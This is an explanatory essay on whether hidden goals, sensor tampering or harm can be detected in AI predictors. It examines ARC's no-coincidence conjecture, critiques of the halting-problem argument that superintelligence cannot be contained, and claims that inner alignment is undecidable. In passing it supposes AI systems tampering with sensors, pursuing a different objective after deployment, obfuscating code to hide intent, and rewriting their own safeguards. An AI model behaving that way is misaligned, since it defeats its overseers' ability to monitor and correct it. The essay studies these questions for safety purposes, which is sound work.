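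Christiano's hardest test case is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a random whole number a below n, divide aⁿ by n, and check whether the remainder is a. If n is prime, the test always passes. It also passes for every a when n is a Carmichael number, which is a product of two or more different primes p where each p − 1 divides n − 1.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each of these primes gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by any of the three. Therefore 561 passes the test for every a, just as a prime does, but it passes because of a coincidence between its factors,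 whereas a prime passes because its only prime factor is itself.

In this example we can tell the mechanisms apart with a better test, the Miller-Rabin test, which uses square roots of 1. When we divide by a prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and the prime minus 1. When we divide by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560 and its square leaves remainder 1, 561 cannot be prime.

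Christiano knew of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms could produce the same output and no efficient method could tell which was responsible. He still guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some formal version of ARC's claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A claim about all circuits would have consequences throughout mathematics, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Training might find a predictor with two mechanisms without finding any way to distinguish them, just as people knew the Fermat test long before they knew a reliable way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers.

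Combining obfuscation with the gated predictor shows that a method can exist without our being able to find it. Suppose a circuit for up to 100 flips uses D's formula for histories shorter than 50 flips and A's search for the rest. We can tell which mechanism produced an answer by counting the flips, but if the circuit is obfuscated, no efficient general procedure can determine the mechanism from the code. A procedure that correctly reported a search on 60 flips would also have to report none when given an obfuscated circuit for D, so it would tell the two circuits apart, which the obfuscation prevents.

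Christiano argues that if distinct mechanisms can be impossible to tell apart efficiently, better interpretability would not solve the problem, because there would be no feasible method of recognising tampering to discover. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as sensors so well protected that tampering with them is harder than doing the intended task. Christiano also suggests that an AI system might have to understand that it is tampering to succeed, and that this understanding might be detectable even if the predictor's two mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently.

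### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC later made a more precise claim about whether surprising behaviour in a circuit always has an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, Gowers would expect an explanation.

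Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Take such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of doing so. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, the probability that it had property P would be about

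(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, more than a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about 1,024 of them to produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that some polynomial-time verifier, given a circuit and a piece of advice, meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, there is advice of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept. The advice serves as an explanation of why the circuit has property P.

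Neyman chose the property so that random testing would not be enough. In an earlier version, the property was that a circuit returns 1 on every input, but a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always returned 1, without any advice. For large n, an ordinary reversible circuit could violate property P on such a small proportion of inputs that sampling would almost never find a violation.

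The 1% margin for error also matters because deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. Any logical formula with n variables can be turned into a circuit that receives three blocks of n bits and uses the first block as values for the variables. If the formula is true for those values, the circuit leaves everything unchanged, and otherwise it flips every bit in the last block. The circuit has property P exactly when the formula is never true. A verifier that never accepted a circuit without the property would therefore give short proofs that formulas are never true, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The conjecture is weaker because it allows the verifier to sometimes accept a plausible explanation for a circuit that lacks the property.

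The evidence so far is limited. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, those generated to have property P had a very obvious structure that explained why they had it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Neyman expects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

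ARC is interested in the conjecture because a neural network's accuracy on its training data would also be an outrageous coincidence in a random network. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence that this accuracy can always be explained and change its research direction. If it is true, the explanations exist but may still be infeasible to find. Obfuscation doesn't clearly refute the conjecture, because the advice for an obfuscated circuit could include the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, which the verifier could check by rerunning the obfuscator.

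An explanation of a predictor's accuracy could also help find a planner. The obvious explanation for A's accuracy includes the search, since A is accurate because it scores every fraction on its list and the score peaks at the true probability. The explanation for D is Laplace's derivation of the formula, which involves no search. But Neyman acknowledges that the conjecture doesn't require the advice to describe a circuit's structure. A verifier could accept advice that establishes A's accuracy another way, for example by proving that A gives the same answers as D.

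## The claim that a superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), a widely reported paper, uses the halting problem to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of an AI system far more intelligent than people. A first version appeared in 2016. The paper proves a correct theorem about all programs, but its conclusion about one kind of machine does not follow from that theorem. Many other arguments that nobody can know what an AI system will do make the same mistake.

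### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

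To show that no algorithm can compute Harm, they use a program with two instructions:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

T can be any Turing machine and I any input. HaltHarm runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. Harm is the problem of deciding whether a program R harms people when run on data D. An algorithm for Harm could take HaltHarm as R and the pair (T, I) as D, and would then determine whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do this for every pair, so Harm is undecidable.

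The proof is valid. It works like the earlier proof about writing a dollar sign, with HarmHumans in place of the dollar sign, and it does not need Rice's theorem.

In this proof the program stays the same and only its input changes. So even for one particular program, there may be no algorithm that sorts every input into harmful and harmless. But it is easy to tell that HaltHarm is unsafe to release, because it harms people whenever someone gives it a machine that halts. Only someone determined to run HaltHarm needs to solve the undecidable problem of finding all the inputs on which it would do no harm.

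Control is hard to compute because it must allow every harmless run. A gatekeeper could prevent all harm from HaltHarm by always blocking it. It could also let HaltHarm run and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans, which requires no prediction. Real harm rarely has its own labelled instruction, so a monitor might recognise a harmful action too late. This problem is serious but separate from the one in the theorem, which gives harm an explicit instruction.

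*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more careful version of the result. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check. If programs must never perform a certain operation, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it performs that operation. But no rulebook can confirm every safe program without also confirming an unsafe one as safe.

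Confidentiality is harder still to verify. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. No algorithm can confirm every program that complies, because two reports that match so far may differ later. It is also impossible for an algorithm to confirm every program that leaks, because when one report stops short of the other, it may have ended or may just be slow to continue.

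Pérez-Acle also proves that any rulebook of n bits that never passes an unsafe program must fail to pass some safe program of about n bits. The proof uses a self-referential program like `contrary`. These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle says they do not show that deployed systems fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from adversarial programs and was not typical.

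### From every program to one machine

Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to a superintelligence by adding Assumption 2. Under this assumption, R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine. It also assumes that R's input can include anything a universal machine could run, and that R's programming language contains the operation HarmHumans. The researchers infer that a superintelligent machine is in effect a superset of all Turing machines, and that nobody can compute whether it will harm people.

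Here is a program that meets these conditions:

```
run_and_report(T, I):
    run T on I in isolation
    print "finished"
```

A program with two instructions can run any Turing machine T on any input I and then, if T halts, print "finished". No algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether the program will print "finished". But we can prove that it never calls HarmHumans, an operation available in its language, by reading the two instructions. Like the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, this proof relies on the fact that running T in isolation harms nobody. The ability to simulate any machine therefore makes some questions about a system's conduct undecidable, but its safety can still be easy to prove.

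If a system instead carries out whatever instructions the simulated machine produces, including HarmHumans, its safety is again easy to settle. The system is unsafe, because some machine will produce that instruction.

The hard cases are systems that do harm only if some difficult question has a particular answer. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, so nobody can currently certify that it is safe. Such a program can be very small. Blanchard and colleagues report a 25-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

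A single system's safety can be very hard to prove, and sometimes impossible to prove from a given set of axioms. The difficulty depends on what would make the system do harm. For example, a program that does harm only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is hard to certify as safe, even though it runs one fixed search and can't simulate arbitrary machines.

### The reply from Cambridge

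The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) within weeks. CSER points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, and that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Researchers have also formally verified programs much larger than the one in CSER's example, including an operating system.

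CSER adds that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. People can therefore simulate any program too, but CSER notes that we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing which computations to carry out.

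According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is slightly too strong, because some very hard programs arise without anyone designing them. For example, Blanchard and colleagues needed individual proofs for thirteen five-state machines that came from a systematic enumeration. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

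Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered the main objection in 2016. In both versions of their paper, they say that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that such verification cannot help contain a superintelligence, which would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input.

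Writing a predictor in a Turing-complete language doesn't rule out a proof about it. The coin predictor D's one-line formula would be just as easy to check in such a language. A wide range of inputs doesn't rule out a proof either, since the argument from the slope of S covers every possible history of flips.

The point about the state of the world is stronger. A proof that a system will not harm people requires a mathematical definition of harm and a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and the proof is only as reliable as that definition and model. Nobody has a definition or a model adequate for a superintelligence. But a system that could not simulate other machines would pose the same problem, and computability theory does not show that the problem is insoluble.

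Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment to the busy beaver problem. When they wrote, it was unknown whether about 40 five-state machines ever halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence with far more states would be harder to inspect. Blanchard and colleagues have since determined which five-state machines halt. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. A million-state machine that writes a 1 and moves right in each state, then halts after the last, is easy to understand, while nobody knows whether the six-state Antihydra halts.

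### What a cautious gatekeeper can do

The 2021 version correctly adds that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper contains a similar statement, but its headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim.

Alfonseca and colleagues then conclude that any practical method for deciding whether a machine is harmful must have a positive error rate. This is true of a method that must return "harmful" or "harmless" for every program. A gatekeeper can instead refuse every program that comes without a proof of safety. If its definition of harm is right and its proof checker works, it will never pass a harmful program, although it will refuse some safe ones.

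Pérez-Acle describes a similar compromise. A gatekeeper may be required to admit some programs and refuse others, but free to do either with the rest. It then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark, 2023) proposes requiring an AI system to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. This requirement could apply even to a system that nobody understands, because a proof checker always halts, however clever the system that produced the proof. The proposal does not contradict the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, because some safe actions would have no available proof and the system could not take them.

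More recently, Haider argues that several results, including the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, together prove containment impossible. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. These need separate treatment. For example, we can't always predict whether the program run_and_report will print "finished", but it always meets the requirement never to call HarmHumans.

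### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that the result may no longer hold if the system changes its own code. No algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether the next change will preserve its safety. The paper concludes that we can certify that a system will stay safe only if it has stopped changing what it computes, and is therefore no longer general.

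This argument also applies a result about systems in general to each individual system. For example, a system could be able to rewrite all its code except a final filter that replaces any output on a forbidden list with a blank. Its answers can change after every rewrite, but we can prove once that it will never return a forbidden output.

Gumbau Mezquita says that every shield of this kind sacrifices something, possibly the generality of the changes a system can make. The system with the filter cannot rewrite the filter, but it can still run any program internally. No theorem shows that a system must be able to remove its own safeguards to count as general.

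### The condition missing from Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, which they state as "any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable", where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and some don't. Their version omits the condition that the property must be behavioural.

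Without that condition the statement is false. Having fewer than 100 states is a non-trivial property by their definition, because some Turing machines have it and others don't, but anyone can decide it by counting. CSER's reply also omits the condition, since it describes Rice's result as covering "any particular property". Gumbau Mezquita includes the condition and gives "at most 100 states" as an example of a decidable property.

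The omission affects the claim about recognising superintelligence, but not the theorem about harm, which has its own proof. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once. Fox makes a similar point about containment. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then return a harmless answer. It would compute the same function as a machine that never wrote the secret, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret before it was erased.

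If Fox is right, neither property is behavioural, so Rice's theorem does not apply to either. Fox infers that both may be decidable, but simple reductions make this unlikely. For containment, given any program T, we can write a second program that runs T in isolation and then publishes the secret. The second program is contained exactly when T never halts.

Let E be an intelligent program and T any program. On a question of length n, a new program runs T for n steps, then answers as E would if T is still running and returns nonsense if T has halted. The new program is therefore E with a short delay if T never halts, but it fails on every question above a certain length if T halts. So if a short delay doesn't stop a program from being intelligent, but failing on all long questions does, no algorithm can recognise intelligence in every program.

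### Arguments about source code and trained networks

Similar reasoning is common in forum discussions. The post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* responds to thought experiments in which one agent reads another's code and acts on what it finds, for example by working out the other agent's decision theory and then blackmailing it. The post argues that Rice's theorem prevents an agent from determining another agent's decision theory, or even its own.

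Commenters replied that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but that we can still prove things about specific ones, such as a program that only returns 0. One commenter objected that the argument would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. Another pointed to programming languages such as Idris and Coq, whose rules ensure that every accepted program halts. Some other questions about those programs remain undecidable.

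The post's example may also fall outside Rice's theorem. Two agents could make the same choice in every situation while using different decision theories, just as A and D return the same fractions. In that case, the decision theory an agent uses is a mechanism property. In practice, how well an agent could read another's code would depend on how that code was written. An agent that wanted others to trust it could use simple code and supply proofs, while one with something to hide could obfuscate its code.

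Some forum writers apply the argument to machine learning. Nobody writes a trained network's weights by hand, so these writers regard the network as an arbitrary program. They take Rice's theorem to mean that nothing non-trivial can be proved about such a program, and conclude that no AI system built by current methods can be aligned with human aims.

This argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, it means that an algorithm must give the right answer for every program. A trained network is arbitrary only in the everyday sense that nobody planned its details. It is still one particular program, usually of fixed size, so every question about its answers is decidable in principle. The conclusion also confuses being aligned with being provably aligned, since a network could be safe even if nobody ever found a proof.

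Defenders of the argument reply that a proof about one network is not enough, because developers need a method that works for whatever their training produces. But training with a fixed design produces only networks of that design, a far narrower class than all programs. The method could also reject any network it could not verify, as long as it accepted some useful ones.

The argument does contain good practical reasons to doubt that developers will soon be able to prove much about large trained networks, and none of them depends on Rice's theorem. Programmers who want provably correct software usually plan for the proof from the start, but ordinary training does not. It rewards good performance on examples, which is weak evidence about rare inputs. An exact check can also be far too slow for large networks.

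### What would follow for a predictor

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues were right that nobody could prove a superintelligent machine harmless, we would still not know whether a predictor contained goals, because being harmful and containing a planner are different properties. Program A contains a planner but is harmless, because it only predicts coin flips. A predictor without goals could do great harm by helping someone build a weapon, if it accurately estimated which of several designs would work.

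We can also prove that a program contains no planner even if we don't know whether the program is harmful. Suppose we alter D so that it first tests a polynomial equation on all whole numbers from −(h+t) to h+t, and publishes a dangerous secret if it finds a solution. Its code tests numbers and applies a formula, so it contains no planner under the structural definition. But no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether the program will ever publish the secret.

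Assumption 2 may not apply to a predictor. A predictor that always answers within a fixed time can't run every Turing machine until it halts, and any predictor's only action is to return a probability.

We could apply the argument to goals by replacing HarmHumans with a planner, so that a program runs T and then starts A's search. This is essentially the gated predictor, so no algorithm could decide for every such program whether its planner ever runs. We could still prove the answer for particular programs.

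## The claim that inner alignment is undecidable

Inner alignment is the question of whether an AI system has learned the objective its developers intended. It bears more directly on hidden goals than the question of whether the system will harm people does. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) claims that inner alignment is undecidable. The proof needs a small repair, but the theorem is correct. However, it concerns a model's outputs, not its objective. The paper first appeared as a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

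### A program that contradicts its verifier

Melo and colleagues assume that developers have already stated exactly what they want. They represent this specification as a judge J, a program that takes an input and an output and accepts or rejects the output. J must accept at least one output for every input and reject at least one output for some input. A model is aligned if J accepts its output on every input. For the coin predictors, J could accept an answer only if it equals (h+1)/(h+t+2). After 3 heads and 1 tail, this judge accepts only 2/3.

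Suppose a verifier V could read the code of any model and any judge and always return the right verdict. Melo and colleagues describe an adversary that, like the program `contrary`, runs V on its own code and then does the opposite. With the details filled in, it could look like this, where J rejects the output `bad` on the input `i0`:

```
adversary(i):
    if V(code of adversary, code of J) = "aligned" and i = i0:
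        return bad
    else:
        return the first output that J accepts for i
```

If V returns "aligned", the adversary gives a rejected output on `i0`. If V returns "misaligned", the adversary gives an accepted output on every input. V is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists. In the version that Melo and colleagues describe, the adversary otherwise behaves like some ordinary model M. This construction fails if M gives a rejected output on some other input, because V is then right to call the adversary misaligned.

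### The case where the machine never halts

Melo and colleagues also sketch a proof that uses the halting problem. Let P be the property of being aligned, M any Turing machine, and i any input. They construct a machine M′ that first simulates M on i. If M halts, M′ then computes a function that has P. If M does not halt, they state that M′ computes a function that lacks P. An algorithm that decides P would therefore decide whether M halts on i.

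The proof's step for the case where M never halts needs a repair. In that case, M′ never gets past the simulation, so its table of answers is blank. Whether a program with a blank table is aligned depends on the definition. If an aligned program must return an accepted output on every input, the blank program is misaligned and the proof works. But if an aligned program only has to avoid rejected outputs, the blank program is aligned. M′ then has P whether or not M halts, so deciding whether M′ has P doesn't determine whether M halts.

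The judge evaluates only finished outputs, so it does not determine whether a program that never halts counts as aligned. Melo and colleagues want developers to require halting as well, which suggests the stricter definition, under which such a program is not aligned. The same ambiguity affects other rules. Pérez-Acle points out that a program that runs forever in silence obeys a rule that forbids some action but breaks a rule that every request must get an answer.

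We can prove undecidability under the looser definition by making M′ return a rejected output on `i0` once the simulation ends. M′ is then misaligned exactly when M halts. This is the same step as replacing a property with its opposite in the proof of Rice's theorem.

Melo and colleagues make another slip in justifying their use of Rice's theorem. They say that two machines that accept the same language are either both aligned or both misaligned. But a machine's language is usually the set of inputs it accepts, which leaves out what it returns. If finishing counts as accepting, D accepts the same inputs as a program that always returns 1/2, but only D passes the coin judge. The argument works if we replace "language" with "function".

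### An objective and a judge of outputs

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" for a different problem, that of eliminating any gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Training searches for a model that scores well on the base objective. If that model is itself an optimizer, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between outputs. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend.

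Melo and colleagues cite this work and describe the same danger, a model that pursues the intended objective in training and a different one after deployment. But they then ask whether the model implements the specified objective, which they define as passing the judge on every input. A judge can evaluate any program, including one that is not an optimizer and therefore has no mesa-objective to align. Hubinger and colleagues also say that a model's internal workings entirely determine its mesa-objective, but the judge evaluates only inputs and outputs.

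D and A show the difference. They return the same fraction on every history, so any judge of outputs must give them the same verdict, and the coin judge passes both. D has no objective, while A searches for the answer with the best expected log score. A's developers select predictors by the same criterion, so A's mesa-objective matches the base objective.

We can change A's objective without changing its answers. If p is the posterior probability of heads, the expected squared error of answering q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. A version of A that minimises squared error therefore also passes the judge on every input, even though its mesa-objective is not the base objective. A program can also fail despite having the right objective, for example if it maximises the expected log score but considers only multiples of 0.1 as answers.

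| Program | Objective used in its search | Answer after 3 heads and 1 tail | Coin judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | 2/3 | Accepts |
| A | Expected log score | 2/3 | Accepts |
| A with squared error | Expected squared error | 2/3 | Accepts |
| A with tenths only | Expected log score | 7/10 | Rejects |

Passing the judge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inner alignment in the original sense.

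Fox's definitions, from the same year as the preprint, separate the two questions. A *trait* is any set of machines. Fox calls a trait semantic if it concerns behaviour and syntactic if it concerns mechanism. Producing outputs that pass a judge is a semantic trait, so Rice's theorem covers it. Searching with squared error as the objective is a syntactic trait, since one program in the table has it and two others that compute the same function lack it.

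Melo and colleagues overlook this distinction in a background section that they added to the paper's 2025 version after the preprint. They list whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state among the questions that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. The theorem does not apply to this question because reaching an internal state is a mechanism property. The question is decidable for a network of fixed size with a limited input.

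For arbitrary programs, the original question is also undecidable, but for a different reason. We can adapt the gated predictor to use A while a Turing machine T is running and the squared-error version after T halts. All these predictors pass the judge, but an algorithm that could decide whether such a predictor ever pursues the wrong objective could also decide whether T halts.

Melo and colleagues could reply that if the judge captures everything the developers care about, a model that passes on every input is good enough, whatever its objective. This is reasonable, but developers usually ask about a model's objective because they can't check every input. If they knew the model was pursuing the wrong objective, they would have reason to worry about its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

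The judge could also read a log of the model's internal steps. If the model writes the log, A can print whatever D would have printed, but if a trusted interpreter writes it, the judge can tell A from D. Whether a program passes then depends on how it computes its answers, not just on which function it computes, so the proof based on Rice's theorem no longer applies.

### Replacing rejected outputs

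Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. They do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible.

Their simplest method is a filter that runs the model and gives the output to J. If J rejects the output, the filter returns a substitute that J accepts. As long as the model and J always halt, J accepts what the filter returns for every input. This is consistent with the theorem because nobody has to determine whether the original model was aligned.

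For example, an image classifier's confidence that a picture shows a cat might come out above 1 or below 0. Developers can add a step that forces the number into the range from 0 to 1. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that filtering takes extra time, that a substitute may be less useful than a real answer, and that defining the judge is the hardest part. They compare the method to Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs from language models. Those filters are learned from data, so they come without a proof.

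The protection a filter gives depends on how many answers its judge rejects. If the judge requires only that answers lie between 0 and 1, a coin predictor with the goal of getting people to bet on heads can always answer 1. The coin judge leaves the predictor no choice, because it accepts only one answer for each history. But anyone who can write that judge already knows the formula and doesn't need a predictor.

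A filter also does not change the model's internal workings. If we put the coin judge around A, the judge never has to replace an answer, and A still runs its search every time.

### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues also propose building every system from a finite set of models and operations that provably have some property. If the operations preserve the property, every system built this way has it, and there are infinitely many such systems. This works well for halting. A feedforward network consists of additions, multiplications and activation functions, all of which halt, so any finite combination of them also halts.

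A judge may reject a combination of parts that it approves individually. Suppose the judge J accepts an output if it differs from the input by at most 1. A program that adds 1 to its input passes, but running it twice adds 2, which J rejects. For each judge, developers would have to find operations that preserve its approval and prove that they do.

Combining parts that are not planners can also easily produce a planner. A consists of arithmetic, comparisons and a loop, none of which is a planner, but together they search for the answer with the best score. To guarantee a goal-free system in this way, a developer would need rules for combining parts and a proof that no permitted combination performs a search. Melo and colleagues do not consider this, since the property they want to preserve concerns outputs.

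Any method of this kind also excludes some functions that always-halting programs can compute. Suppose it generates a list of programs that always halt and return numbers. Another program could take n, run the nth program on the list with input n, and add 1 to the result. This program always halts, but it computes a different function from every program on the list. The omission may not matter to a developer who needs only one good predictor.

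### Forced halting

Melo and colleagues propose making AI systems halt, as their paper's title indicates. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so in practice its software stops it after a fixed number of steps. They warn that halting is no longer guaranteed when someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, which acts, observes the result and acts again. They suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

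They claim that if we can decide whether these systems halt, we can also decide whether they are aligned. Halting alone is not enough for this. If a verifier V always halts, the adversary above does too, and V is wrong about it. Passing the coin judge also means being an exact predictor, which is undecidable even among programs that always halt, so no verifier can be right about all of them.

The missing condition is a limit on the inputs. Melo and colleagues' example has one, since it is a network with L input bits that we can run on all 2ᴸ inputs. A counter that stops the program within T steps, with the same T for every input, has a similar effect. The program can then read at most T symbols of its input, so only finitely many different runs are possible. If the judge has a fixed limit too, we can check every case.

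Forcing programs to halt helps even if inputs can be arbitrarily long, because a search can then expose any misaligned program by trying inputs until the judge rejects an output. Without forced halting, a program can be misaligned under the stricter definition because it runs forever on some input, and no search can confirm this in every case.

A finite check may still be far too slow. Melo and colleagues recommend keeping the number of steps tractable and give 2⁸⁰ as an example, in contrast to 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. At a billion steps per second, a single run of 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years. A supercomputer performing a billion billion steps per second would take two weeks.

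Reading the code can't always avoid this much computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps must take roughly T steps on some short program. The proof uses a program much like the adversary, which makes the checker's verdict wrong if the checker reaches it before time runs out.

With about 2m bits of memory, we can check whether a program that has m bits ever misbehaves on a given input. We simulate the program while counting up to 2ᵐ steps, by which point it has either halted or begun to repeat itself. Melo and colleagues therefore overstate the memory required when they also argue that verifying one finite computer takes a much larger one, which in turn needs a larger one still. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker for all such programs needs nearly m bits, apart from an amount that depends on the length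 of its own code. The main obstacle is the time needed to run 2ᵐ steps.

As another way to ensure halting, Melo and colleagues suggest giving the system a utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds every possible reward. They illustrate the need for it with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. A system that maximised U would have a reason to stop, but a trained model might not maximise the function its developers chose. That is the inner alignment problem in its original sense, so this method of securing halting assumes a solution to it. A counter outside the model works whatever the model's objective is. It also avoids giving an objective to a predictor that is supposed to have none.

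Neither method shows whether a system plans. A always halts, but a system that always halts can still plan. For example, a chess program with ten seconds per move can spend all ten searching for a good move.

### How others have used the result

By mid-2025, Wikipedia's article *Inner alignment* defined the term as ensuring that a trained model reliably pursues the objective its designers intended. Its theory section covered only the result and proposals of Melo and colleagues. The article stated that the result applies only to arbitrary models, but a reader could still easily conclude that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable which objective a model pursues.

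One forum post cites the paper as evidence that nobody can prove a general-purpose AI system safe. The paper does not support that conclusion, and Melo and colleagues want developers to build provably aligned systems. Pérez-Acle cites the paper more narrowly, for restricted designs with fixed-length inputs, where an exact check is possible.

Großmann (2026) continues the broader argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* without citing the paper, relying instead on Agarwal, Yao, and Alfonseca and colleagues. Großmann argues that no one can guarantee the alignment of a complex AI system across open-ended conditions, even after choosing a precise target. The argument includes both results about verifying outputs and the worry that a model might behave well in training while keeping a different internal objective. As with the coin predictors, a proof about outputs would not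 show what the model's internal objective is.

Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify. Großmann thinks they still matter because a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases. But a guarantee can be general by covering every system or by covering every input to one system. Undecidability rules out a verifier that works for every system. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose covers every input to one system, and the undecidability results do not prevent it from working.

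Großmann has other reasons for doubt that do not depend on undecidability. One is that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Großmann also cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify settings in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. Melo and colleagues require only that the judge be computable, so a suitable judge could exist and still be too slow to use.

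## The claim that a unique optimum leaves no room for hidden goals

Developers who can't check a finished predictor for goals could instead choose a training objective whose loss is lowest for only one set of answers, the right ones. A predictor that reaches this minimum cannot bias its answers towards a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues base part of the safety case for their Scientist AI on this argument. It is correct about the answers, but it doesn't show how the predictor computes them, and real training does not reach the exact minimum.

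### Why log loss has one minimum

Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. If p is the posterior probability of heads, the expected loss of answering q is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

We can split this into two parts by adding and subtracting the expected loss of answering p:

L(q) = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first part is the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the flip is even for someone who knows p. It doesn't depend on q, so no predictor can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from answering q instead of p.

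As the slope of the expected log score showed for program A, q = p is the only best answer, so the divergence is zero there and positive everywhere else. After 3 heads and 1 tail, the entropy is 0.637. Answering 1/2 adds 0.057 to the loss, and answering 2/3 adds nothing.

When a predictor answers many questions, its loss is a weighted average over them. The average is at its minimum only if the divergence is zero on every question with nonzero weight. If a question has zero weight, the predictor can give any answer to it without raising the loss.

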